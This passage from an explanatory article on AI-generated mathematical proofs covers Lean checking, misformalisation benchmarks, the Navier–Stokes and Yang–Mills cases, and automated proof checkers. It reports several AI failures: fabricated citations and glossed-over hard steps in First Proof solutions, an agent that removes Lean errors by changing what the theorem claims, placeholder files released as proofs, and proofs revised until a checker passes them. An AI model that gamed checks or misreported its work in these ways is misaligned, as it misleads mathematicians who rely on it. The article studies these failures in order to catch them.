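Rubinstein ran the Comparator test on the short version without the sandbox, which his university's computers didn't allow. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the test with the sandbox on and got the same result. Since a valid proof of the same statements exists, the hypothesis no longer depends on whether the last runs on the original version finished.

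A false proof would now have to exploit a flaw in every one of these kernels, two of which have formal proofs of correctness. The result does not extend to every function that mathematicians call an L-function, and the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" often refers to broader families than the proof covers.

### Correct proofs that nobody can explain

According to Maier, nobody could explain the whole proof when it came out, including Alpöge, who wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of it. Michael Rubinstein began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, and it had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide reduces the proof's main inequality to 13 simpler claims but does not fully prove any of them. Readers have to rely on the Lean files for the missing parts.

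The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of mathematicians' values, says that proofs provide the highest degree of certainty and also impart understanding. The Lean files provide the certainty. An explanation would add understanding by showing which ideas make the proof work and whether they might apply to the broader families of L-functions. It would also let mathematicians teach the argument and adapt it to other problems.

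*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the first reactions to the proof. Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were, with a human-readable proof about fluid flow first and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, last. Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand but thought extracting its ideas would take years.

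A paper written to accompany a Lean proof may not supply the explanation that the Lean proof lacks. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof. In such a case, the kernel's acceptance of the Lean proof supports the theorem but is not evidence that the written argument is valid.

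For many uses, it is enough to know that the theorem is true. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the version now proved no longer depend on an assumption. For example, a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976 is certain to give the right answer if the generalised hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Understanding the proof of the hypothesis would not make the test's answer any more reliable.

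Users of the planner LeanPlan can likewise rely on the Lean proofs about its estimates even if they find those proofs unreadable. Other programs can also use a formal theorem directly. By 22 November, volunteers had combined the Riemann proof with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, an upper limit on the sum of a number's divisors.

Hales has good reason to welcome such proofs because he values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. Formal checking can also help mathematicians who already understand their arguments. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses AI to verify his own papers in Lean and explains how others can do the same. Formal checking might have helped with OpenAI's October release. Three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code, contained a sign error and have since been retracted.

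Correctness alone is a less satisfactory standard for a library that others will build on. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but object to calls to do it as fast as possible. They warn that doing it badly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. Sernau's team published a second edition of the Riemann proof meant for readers. At 300,000 lines, it is about four times as long as the compact edition.

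## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Number theorists had vetted a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge released his proof. Most theorems have no such version, so someone has to translate them into Lean first. A misformalisation is a formal statement that doesn't mean the same thing as the theorem its author intended.

Every prime number greater than 2 is odd. A correct Lean version of this fact begins:

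```
theorem primes_are_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : 2 < p) : Odd p
```

There are two conditions, that *p* is prime and that *p* is greater than 2, and the conclusion is that *p* is odd. A university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, changes one of the conditions:

```
theorem primes_are_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

Since 4 is not prime, no number meets both conditions, which makes the theorem vacuously true. Lean accepts its one-line proof. Lean would also accept a proof that every such *p* is even, or that it equals a million.

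The kernel can't detect the mistake because it receives only the formal statement and the proof, not the English sentence. The name `primes_are_odd` is just a label, and changing it to `riemann_hypothesis` wouldn't affect the check. Using several kernels doesn't help, since they all receive the same formal statement.

Some translation mistakes make the statement impossible to prove, and someone will eventually ask why. For example, if the translator leaves out the condition 2 < *p* from "every prime greater than 2 is odd", the statement becomes "every prime is odd", which is false because 2 is prime. But if the translator writes 3 < *p*, the statement is true and doesn't cover the number 3. The kernel will accept a proof of it, and only a careful reader will notice the omission.

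A finished proof is evidence that a formal statement isn't too strong, but not that it is strong enough. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Buzzard writes on Xena that about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to the statement, and that he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition of a sporadic group would probably leave the real one off the list, making the theorem false. But a mistake that let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

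The theorem in the Lean code may also differ from the paper's. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it does.

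### How often experts get it wrong

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka et al., 2026) presents AnnalsChallenge, 50 theorems stated in Lean without proofs. Each is the main result of a paper published since 2020 in the Annals, one of the top journals in pure mathematics. The team rated 207 papers by how hard their main results would be to state with Mathlib's existing definitions, and started with the easiest. They wrote the 50 statements by hand over ten months, then reviewed each one for missing conditions, mishandled special cases and departures from the paper.

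Next, the team had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search every file for misformalisations. The models found nothing significant in 32 files. In 11, they found mistakes that the team had made and its reviewers had missed. In the remaining seven, the published theorem itself was false because the paper had left out a condition. The team checked the models' findings and corrected all the statements before releasing them.

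Most of the missing conditions were trivial. For example, a theorem by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao starts with a finite set and produces a subgroup with no more elements than the set. The paper doesn't exclude the empty set, but the theorem fails in that case because every subgroup has at least one element. A mathematician assumes the set is nonempty without thinking about it, but the Lean statement is false unless it includes that condition.

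The team's own error rate, 11 in 50, is high for experts whose work had already passed a review. It could be higher for the papers they left out, since 36 of the 50 came from the easiest of five levels. Nobody has found another mistake in the 50 since their release. By 2 October, outsiders had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of them, which shows that those 40 are not false as written.

A larger collection, Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, contains research problems in Lean, both solved and unsolved. Browning and colleagues report that on 2 October it held 3,604 statements and had merged 511 corrections of misformalisations. That is about one correction for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed several. The project's own paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), arrives at different totals. It counts 7,559 statements, including 2,144 that only test definitions, and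 sorts 291 corrections by cause:

| Cause | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean read the code differently from the author | 9 | A misplaced bracket turned "do these ratios grow without limit?" into "are these ratios infinite?" |
| A Lean object behaved unexpectedly | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" included the zeros beyond a polynomial's highest power, so no polynomial qualified |
| The author changed or omitted something | 140 | A condition in the source was missing, which made the statement false |
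| The source relied on an unstated convention | 23 | The source meant "for all large enough *N*" but didn't say so |
| The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 | A 1969 version left out the words "at most" from a 1968 problem |
| The source was mathematically wrong | 1 | A missing upper limit made an Erdős problem trivial |

Translators made the first three kinds of mistake, which account for 87% of the corrections.

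An audit of 100 statements from the collection, none of them open problems, found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly in meaning from the intended statement but were at least as hard to prove. Four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than intended, so proving them could have earned undeserved credit.

### Translations by AI models

A translation that compiles may still not say what the original says, so compilation can mislead developers who use it as a measure of quality because it is easy to check. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measures how misleading it is. The researchers had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. If a translation compiled, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each compared it with the original and graded it from 0 to 10. The researchers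 accepted it if both grades were at least 9.

Every system produced translations that compiled but failed this test. The gap between the share that compiled and the share accepted ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. A small gap can also mean that a system's code rarely compiled, which left few translations to reject. The largest gap was for an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search the library and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 198 of the 227 statements (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%).

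Most of the agent's gain in translations that compiled came from the error messages, but nearly half of that gain was translations that failed the test of meaning. An agent can remove an error message by changing what the theorem claims.

These figures depend on two AI judges, so Zhang and colleagues asked people to check the judges' decisions. Three reviewers examined all 67 of the agent's translations that had compiled but been rejected. A majority judged 54 to be wrong and the other 13 faithful, so the reviewers confirmed 23.8 of the 29.5 points. The judges were wrong less often when they accepted a translation. In a random sample of translations by another system, Aristotle, the reviewers agreed with 44 of 46 acceptances. The second judge, Gemini, added little protection because it accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

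Newer models do much better. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejected translations by the two newer models and found real errors in only four. If they are right, most of those rejections were the judge's mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own translations, but the review has some support. Its method had agreed well with people on earlier rejections, and Lean proved nine pairs of differently graded translations equivalent. However, these were textbook statements, which are easier to translate than research theorems, which often need definitions that Mathlib lacks.

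In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu separate three questions that a single success rate can hide. The first, which they call faithfulness, is whether the proof establishes the formal statement without placeholders or improper axioms. Alignment is whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and vacuity is whether the formal problem lacks content, as the theorem about primes equal to 4 does. Their software lists the axioms behind a proof, looks for banned commands, searches for counterexamples using the negated statement, and scores how closely the formal statement matches the original.

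The developers of three AI provers released proofs for miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems. All 635 proofs from DeepSeek and Kimina passed the axiom check, if trusting compiled code is allowed as a shortcut, but the alignment score flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's items on one part of the set as mismatched. The files released as proofs for the third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were the original problems with `sorry` where the proofs should have been.

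The 15.2% is a rough estimate, because the score comes from a language model that measures how similar two texts are. It is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate experts found earlier, but the score and the experts may have flagged different problems.

### Ways to test a statement

The simplest defence is to keep the statement short and build it from library definitions. Using Mathlib's definition of "prime", which many people have reviewed and used, avoids a faulty private definition and leaves less to read. The author can still misuse library definitions. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

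A formal statement can't always be short. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of the Mathlib library because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary concepts.

It also helps if someone else wrote the statement before the proof existed. When Alpöge announced his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Formal Conjectures already contained a statement of the problem, and a formal proof confirmed the result using that statement. An older statement can still be wrong. The collection's version of one Erdős problem mistakenly included an extra condition, although the AI system that solved the problem happened not to use it.

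The next defence is to test special cases. Trying the faulty definition of "all coefficients are odd" on *x*² + *x* + 1 would have revealed the fault. The three visible coefficients are all 1, but the definition also checks the coefficient of *x*³, which is 0 and therefore even, so it rejects the polynomial. Such tests are good at finding definitions that exclude everything or go wrong at zero. They make up more than a quarter of all statements in Formal Conjectures.

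A tester can also try to prove the formal statement's negation. If the proof succeeds, the statement is false, often because a condition is missing. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and people who inspect the results mostly find misformalisations. A surprisingly easy proof is also a warning, since the translation may have made a hard problem trivial. To check whether the statement is vacuous, the tester tries to derive a contradiction from its conditions alone.

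Different tests catch different mistakes in the theorem about primes:

| Formal version | Does it show that 3 is odd? | Can we disprove it? | Do its conditions contradict each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prime greater than 2 is odd | Yes | No | No |
| Every prime is odd | Yes | Yes, with 2 | No |
| Every prime greater than 3 is odd | No | No | No |
| Every prime equal to 4 is odd | No | No | Yes |

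Trying to disprove the formal statement doesn't catch the version that starts above 3, because that version is true. It probably also wouldn't have caught the seven statements in the audit of 100 whose meaning had changed but which were still reasonable problems.

Translating the formal statement back into prose can reveal where its meaning has shifted. A person or model who hasn't seen the original reads the Lean code and writes down what it means, and someone else compares that translation with the original. This catches missing conditions and changes in logical order, such as replacing "every lock has a key that opens it" with "one key opens every lock". It works less well for famous theorems, because a translator who recognises Fermat's Last Theorem may write the familiar wording and overlook that Lean's natural numbers include 0. Removing names and comments from the code first makes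 this less likely.

Finally, a tester can use the formal statement to prove things that should follow from the intended theorem. Deriving "3 is odd" is a small example. A larger one is the proof of Robin's inequality from the formal Riemann hypothesis, which would have been hard to derive from a statement that was too weak. If the tester can't derive an expected consequence, the statement may be too weak, or the derivation may be difficult.

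Proving that two separately written versions are equivalent is a stronger check, but it isn't always practical. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 183 pairs of accepted translations, using an automatic search that proved 113 pairs equivalent and left the other 70 undecided. Equivalent versions can still share a mistake, especially if both writers copied it from the paper.

None of these tests can determine what an ambiguous source meant. Browning and colleagues found that authors in some fields rely on unstated conventions that experts know. A "solution" to a fluid equation, for instance, may have to be smooth or may only have to satisfy the equation on average. When the intended meaning was unclear, the team asked the papers' authors.

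Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that resolving such ambiguities in general is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result rules out a program that translates every mathematical text faithfully, but not a careful check of a particular theorem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI translations checked by Lean's kernel, understandably still leaves people to verify that the statements match the originals.

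### The force in the Navier–Stokes problem

A formal statement can match the official text of a problem exactly and still leave open the question many experts had in mind. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves under pressure, viscosity (its internal friction) and any outside force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's AI system proved that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

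The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for this problem. Charles Fefferman's official description requires a proof of any one of four statements. Statement A is that a fluid filling all of space, with a smooth start and no outside force, stays smooth forever. Statement B is the same claim for a fluid whose motion repeats periodically in space. Statements C and D are that smooth motion can break down in these two settings, possibly with a smooth outside force. OpenAI's theorem establishes C and D.

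The formal statement is very close to the official text. OpenAI took it from Formal Conjectures and changed only technical details such as imports and notation. The theorem in OpenAI's accompanying paper is also stronger than it might have been, because it provides a suitable force for every positive viscosity, and that force acts only within a bounded region and for a limited time.

The dispute is about whether the official text states the real problem. Many experts leave out the force and ask whether a fluid can break down on its own. C doesn't answer this, because A and C could both be true. Fluids might always stay smooth on their own, while a carefully designed force could make one break down. OpenAI's theorem therefore leaves A and B undecided.

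Still, a smooth force of limited strength can't by itself push a fluid to unlimited speed in a finite time. The fluid's own motion has to amplify the force's effect, which OpenAI describes as the technical challenge. The official description has allowed a force since 2000, so this isn't a loophole that an AI system found in a careless translation. OpenAI assigned A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so it was looking for an answer to either version.

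The theorem thus answers the problem as written, but not the version without a force. The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, as Quanta Magazine reported, but it can't determine which version matters more. A precise name avoids much of the confusion. Hales lists the theorem as "Navier-Stokes forced blowup", which makes clear that the proof involves a force.

### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

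Yang–Mills theories underlie the modern description of the forces inside atomic nuclei. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4 gravitons, 2026) traces them to a 1954 paper by Yang and Mills. Physicists have used the quantum versions for decades without a proof that the mathematics is well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced such a proof, with a version in Lean. OpenAI first gave the material to an outside committee, chaired by the physicist David Gross, rather than publishing it. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the group's task as interpreting the result.

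In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a series of public statements, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on 3 November that they were comparing the Lean definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They were also comparing the formal version with OpenAI's prose.

An existence theorem shows only that something fits the theorem's description. A proof that there is a prime greater than 2 doesn't show that 91 is prime. Similarly, a proof that some theory meets general mathematical requirements for a quantum theory would not show that the theory is Yang–Mills, because much simpler theories can meet them too, including ones whose particles never interact.

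The committee ran into such a problem. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them, so the construction was better than the original theorem showed. A kernel would still have accepted the weaker theorem, and only people who knew what a Yang–Mills theory has to be could have seen what was missing.

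*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) lists three fatal weaknesses of automated proof, one of which is specification, the problem of stating what a proof should establish. The committee's experience supports part of this criticism. Five distinguished researchers spent weeks on a single result, and few of the 722 papers in OpenAI's earlier release will get that much attention. But the weakness wasn't fatal here, because the committee found the flaw in the statement and replaced the statement with a stronger one.

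The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier researchers for the work on which the construction rests. Some mathematicians were frustrated that the committee withheld the proof during the review, and Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reports that the first files came out on 10 November. The committee still thinks a short check before release is valuable, but decided that the physics community should set the policy. On 25 November it released all the remaining material from OpenAI, marked each item as unassessed and listed the known problems.

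## Judging proofs written in ordinary language

More than half of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came without Lean code. To decide whether to believe one of them, a mathematician or an AI model has to read the prose and judge whether each step follows.

Measuring how often these readers accept a wrong proof requires proofs that experts have already judged. Many come from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. It began in February 2026 with an informal trial, described in *First Proof* (2026), and has since held two refereed rounds.

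### How referees grade a proof

In the second round, in June 2026, four AI systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 experts refereed them at a two-day meeting, with two or three reading each solution. The organisers labelled the solutions with animal names so that the referees didn't know which system had written each one.

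The referees could rate a solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. When some asked how to tell a minor error from a major one, the organisers told them to imagine another expert repairing the error. It was minor if the referee was confident that nobody would need to check the repair.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was flawless or needed only minor revisions. The referees had help that referees of open problems lack, because each problem's author had already written a correct solution. Their comments show that they compared the AI's ideas with the author's.

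### Why fluent errors pass

Human readers often treat polish as a clue that a proof is correct. A student who can't prove a theorem usually can't write a page that looks like a proof of it, but an AI model can. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the referees repeatedly found that AI solutions worked through the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions said that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result.

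The clearest example was a geometry problem from Larry Guth, which no system solved. One attempted solution easily deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Guth. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the problem itself. All three referees noticed this, but a reader who checked only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong, because the deduction was valid.

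Two solutions to a probability problem each relied on two lemmas that don't seem to appear in the papers they cited. The referees found a counterexample to a lemma in one solution. In the other, even a slightly weaker form of one lemma would settle a version of a conjecture that is still open.

Some errors are easier to catch. Another solution to Guth's problem, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes, contained two false inequalities on its first page. A referee imagined enlarging both boxes by a factor *c*. The left side of each inequality grows by *c*⁴ and the right side by *c*⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size.

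Length also makes errors harder to find. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had AI models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Fable 5.1's proofs averaged 702 words and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 375, compared with 314 in the standard English translation of Euclid. About 40% of the AI models' citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The models often rebuilt an established result from the basics instead of citing it, which gives the reader more steps to check.

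### Asking a model for a verdict

The simplest automatic check is to give a model the problem and the proof and ask whether the proof is correct. Model graders often get more information. For example, the prompts in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) include a marking scheme and a correct solution to compare the proof with, neither of which is available for an open problem.

A 2025 study found that Gemini Deep Think was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs, even though it had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Models have improved a great deal since then. Li and colleagues used an AI judge on 1,395 proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 of propositions that Euclid had proved, and it marked 29 as wrong. Two experts reviewed those 29 and a sample of the proofs that took a different route from Euclid's, and the number judged wrong fell only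 to 26. But the judge could compare each proof with Euclid's, and its false-acceptance rate is unknown because the experts didn't review most of the proofs it had accepted.

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested a judge on 21 proofs of First Proof problems. Experts had found 11 of the proofs correct and 10 wrong. A model that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten wrong ones. The two it missed stated false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous-looking format.

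Sun then built a stricter agent that must write out each step in more detail. It records whether each fact it uses comes from the proof, from outside literature or from basic logic. If it can't complete the steps, it rejects the proof. It caught all 10 wrong proofs but also rejected 3 of the 11 correct ones. One of those three assumed that a certain group was linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. Specialists in that field always assume this, but the agent did not recognize the convention, so it did not add the assumption.

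These are the developer's own figures, and the sample is small. A checker that misses a quarter of all wrong proofs would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

### Looking for errors and confirming them separately

A stricter judge rejects more wrong proofs but also more correct ones. Rejecting a correct proof is a serious loss on a hard problem, where it may be the only one among hundreds of attempts. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for a checker that rejects as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting at most a fixed share of the correct ones, such as 5%. Human experts then read the proofs it accepts.

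Their system, OSVerify, relies on the idea that confirming a suspected error is easier than finding one. It uses two agents:

1. The first agent splits the proof into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again unless it is already simple enough. With the usual settings, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces, including the whole proof.
2. It looks for errors in each piece, with the full proof available for context. For each suspected error, it names the step and explains why the error might invalidate the proof.
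3. The second agent receives the problem, the proof and one suspected error. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or invalidates the proof.
4. The second agent repeats this judgement 16 times for each suspected error. The error's score is the share of judgements that call it fatal.
5. The proof's score is the highest score among its suspected errors, because one fatal error is enough. OSVerify rejects the proof if this score reaches a chosen threshold.

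Suppose the first agent suspects a wrong sign in a side remark, a missing case and a citation to a theorem that doesn't exist. If these errors are rated fatal in 1, 5 and 13 of the 16 judgements, respectively, the proof's score is the highest fraction, 13/16, or about 0.81. With a threshold of 0.75, OSVerify rejects the proof. Lowering the threshold would catch more wrong proofs but also reject more correct ones.

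Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on FirstProof-Eval, a set of 35 correct and 59 wrong proofs from the first two rounds of First Proof. They used a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate checking proofs of problems beyond the checker's ability. They compared OSVerify with a single judgement of the whole proof and with voting, which takes 16 such judgements and rejects the proof if enough of them are negative. They also trained a version of the second agent on examples of fatal and non-fatal errors from other mathematics problems. The table shows the share of wrong proofs that each method rejected.

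| Method | No correct proofs rejected | At most 5% rejected | At most 10% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgement | 0% | 0% | 43.3% |
| Voting | 29.5% | 35.9% | 48.8% |
| OSVerify | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| OSVerify, trained | 57.8% | 62.3% | 62.7% |

The zeros for the single judgement arise because the model rejected more than 5% of the correct proofs, so the only way to meet the limit was to accept every proof. The model may still have spotted some wrong proofs.

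Taking more votes helps only up to a point. If the model overlooks an error 15 times out of 16, a thousand judgements will give a more precise estimate of that rate but won't lower it. Pointing the model to the error can help. When the model judged whole proofs, it gave a wrong proof a higher chance of rejection than a correct one in about 68% of pairs. When it judged specific suspected errors, it did so in 90%.

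The voting rule also matters. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that checks each of its own olympiad proofs 64 times and accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks produce a usable verdict and every usable verdict is favourable. Such a strict rule makes sense when the system can easily write another proof. However, on FirstProof-Eval, a similar rule, which required all 16 votes to be favourable, rejected more than 10% of the correct proofs.

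All the figures in the table come from OSVerify's developers. They chose each method's threshold on the same proofs they used to measure its performance, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The set has only 35 correct proofs, so the 5% limit allows a checker to reject just one of them, and that single proof accounts for the difference between the first and second columns of results.

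### What an acceptance is worth

In a set of 35 correct and 59 wrong proofs, a checker that rejects 58% of wrong proofs accepts about 24.8 of them on average. If it also rejects 5% of correct proofs, the most the limit allows, it accepts about 33.3 of the 35. The chance that an accepted proof is correct is then 33.3/(33.3 + 24.8), or about 57%, compared with 35/94, or 37%, before the check.

In general, let *s* be the share of submitted proofs that are correct, *f* the checker's false-rejection rate, and *r* the share of wrong proofs that it rejects. After an acceptance, the chance that the proof is correct is

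*s*(1 − *f*) / [*s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)]

The next table shows the chance that an accepted proof is correct, calculated with this formula from the rates measured on FirstProof-Eval, with *f* at 5%.

| Share of submitted proofs that are correct | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 22% |
| 37%, as in the test | 47% | 57% | 60% |
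| 50% | 60% | 69% | 72% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 96% |

The chance that an accepted proof is correct depends much more on the share of correct proofs submitted than on the choice of checker. In First Proof's third round, in October 2026, referees judged nine of the ten solutions by a system called ProofCouncil to be correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Another system, Humanize, got none right. If OSVerify had the same error rates on these proofs, about 95% of the ProofCouncil proofs it accepted would be correct, and any Humanize proof it accepted would be wrong.

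The error rates may also change with the source of the proofs. A better system's wrong proofs are probably harder to spot, so OSVerify may catch fewer of them. An AI system that keeps revising a proof until the checker accepts it may also end up with a proof containing errors that the checker tends to miss.

For a hard problem, a rejection is more informative than an acceptance. On the test set, about 95% of the proofs that OSVerify rejects are wrong. If 1,000 proofs arrive and 100 are correct, OSVerify accepts 95 correct proofs and 378 wrong ones. Experts still have to read these 473 proofs, because four out of five are wrong. This is a useful saving over reading all 1,000, though the experts miss five correct proofs.

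For 95% of the proofs it accepts to be correct on the original mix of 35 correct and 59 wrong proofs, a checker would have to reject about 97% of the wrong ones. The trained version came closer on a set of competition problems with 50 correct and 58 wrong proofs, where it rejected 89.6% of the wrong ones, so about 89% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. But its training had included problems from the same competition.

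### Between prose and Lean

Translating a research proof into Lean can be slow and costly. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) proposes an intermediate form that uses ordinary language with some of Lean's structure. A model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. Each module also lists the other modules it relies on, and these dependencies must not form a loop, which rules out circular arguments.

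The model then checks each module separately, assuming the results that module relies on are correct. Another step collects the reported errors and discards those too minor to matter for the purpose at hand. The user can repeat the process and reject the proof if any run finds a serious error.

In one flawed solution to an olympiad problem, an early step proves that a set of numbers can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma wrongly takes this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first claim but not the second. A reader of a long proof may remember the earlier result only roughly and accept the lemma. The rewritten version of the proof puts the exact wording of the earlier result beside the argument that misuses it.

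The method lacks Lean's guarantee because a language model checks the modules and can make mistakes. Also, if the model fills a gap while restating a step, the rewritten proof may pass the check with an argument that the original lacks. Barkallah and colleagues reduce this risk by having a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences.

Pseudo-formalization was tested on 16 solutions from First Proof's second round, 13 of them flawed. The referees' reports identified 24 distinct errors. Recall is the share of these errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of the errors it reports that match one the referees found. With one round of checking, pseudo-formalization had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77. A model that read the original proof in one go had a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.76. Pseudo-formalization therefore found about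 16 of the 24 errors, compared with about 13 for the other model, with similar precision. Repeating the checks raised its recall to 0.71.

Those figures come from the method's developers, one of whom also helps to run First Proof. A difference of three errors could easily be luck. Another language model decided which reported errors matched the referees'. We can't use these figures in the formula for accepted proofs because they count errors rather than proofs, and because three correct proofs are too few to estimate how often the method rejects correct ones.

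The developers also tested pseudo-formalization and the plain judge on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed errors. With a smaller model, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight attempts. Pseudo-formalization found more known errors than the plain judge and raised fewer objections that matched none of them. Some of those unmatched objections may have been correct, since the authors might not have known about or disclosed every mistake.

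### Errors in new results

In OpenAI's October release, papers arrived faster than anyone could review them. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Liu writes that about half of the manuscripts were unverified when they came out.

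OpenAI took less than 24 hours to withdraw the three papers affected by the sign error, Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) that only one of them contained the error and the other two relied on a related construction. The company also revised 14 other papers within days, repairing some proofs, correcting some statements and clarifying some assumptions.

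Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%. This isn't an error rate, because it counts only the fatal errors that someone found in the first few days, when nobody could have read most of the manuscripts carefully.

Nie and colleagues looked more closely at 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. They ran OSVerify with a much stronger model than in their benchmark, and it found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision. A reader could reasonably call such a paper correct or incorrect, because the theorem is true but the proof as written contains an error. The human referees and OSVerify therefore distinguish readily fixable errors from fatal ones.

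Liu and two colleagues used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with an early draft, but OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that human reviewers had also missed. It suggested fixes for the three places the error affected. Agreement among the 12 rounds was weak evidence that the draft was correct because the models could all overlook the same mistake.

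Another manuscript, about two ways of building a basis in representation theory, had a proof that needed repair twice. GPT-6 Pro wrote the first version and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found no errors. OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated the repaired proof.

Liu helped develop OSVerify, and its developers chose which of these cases to report. The cases show that it can find real errors in current research that other models miss, but not how often it misses errors itself, because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in these papers. It also accepted AI-written proofs of three open statements related to the Langlands program, a network of conjectures linking number theory and geometry, and experts later confirmed all three.

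### What human referees add and what they cost

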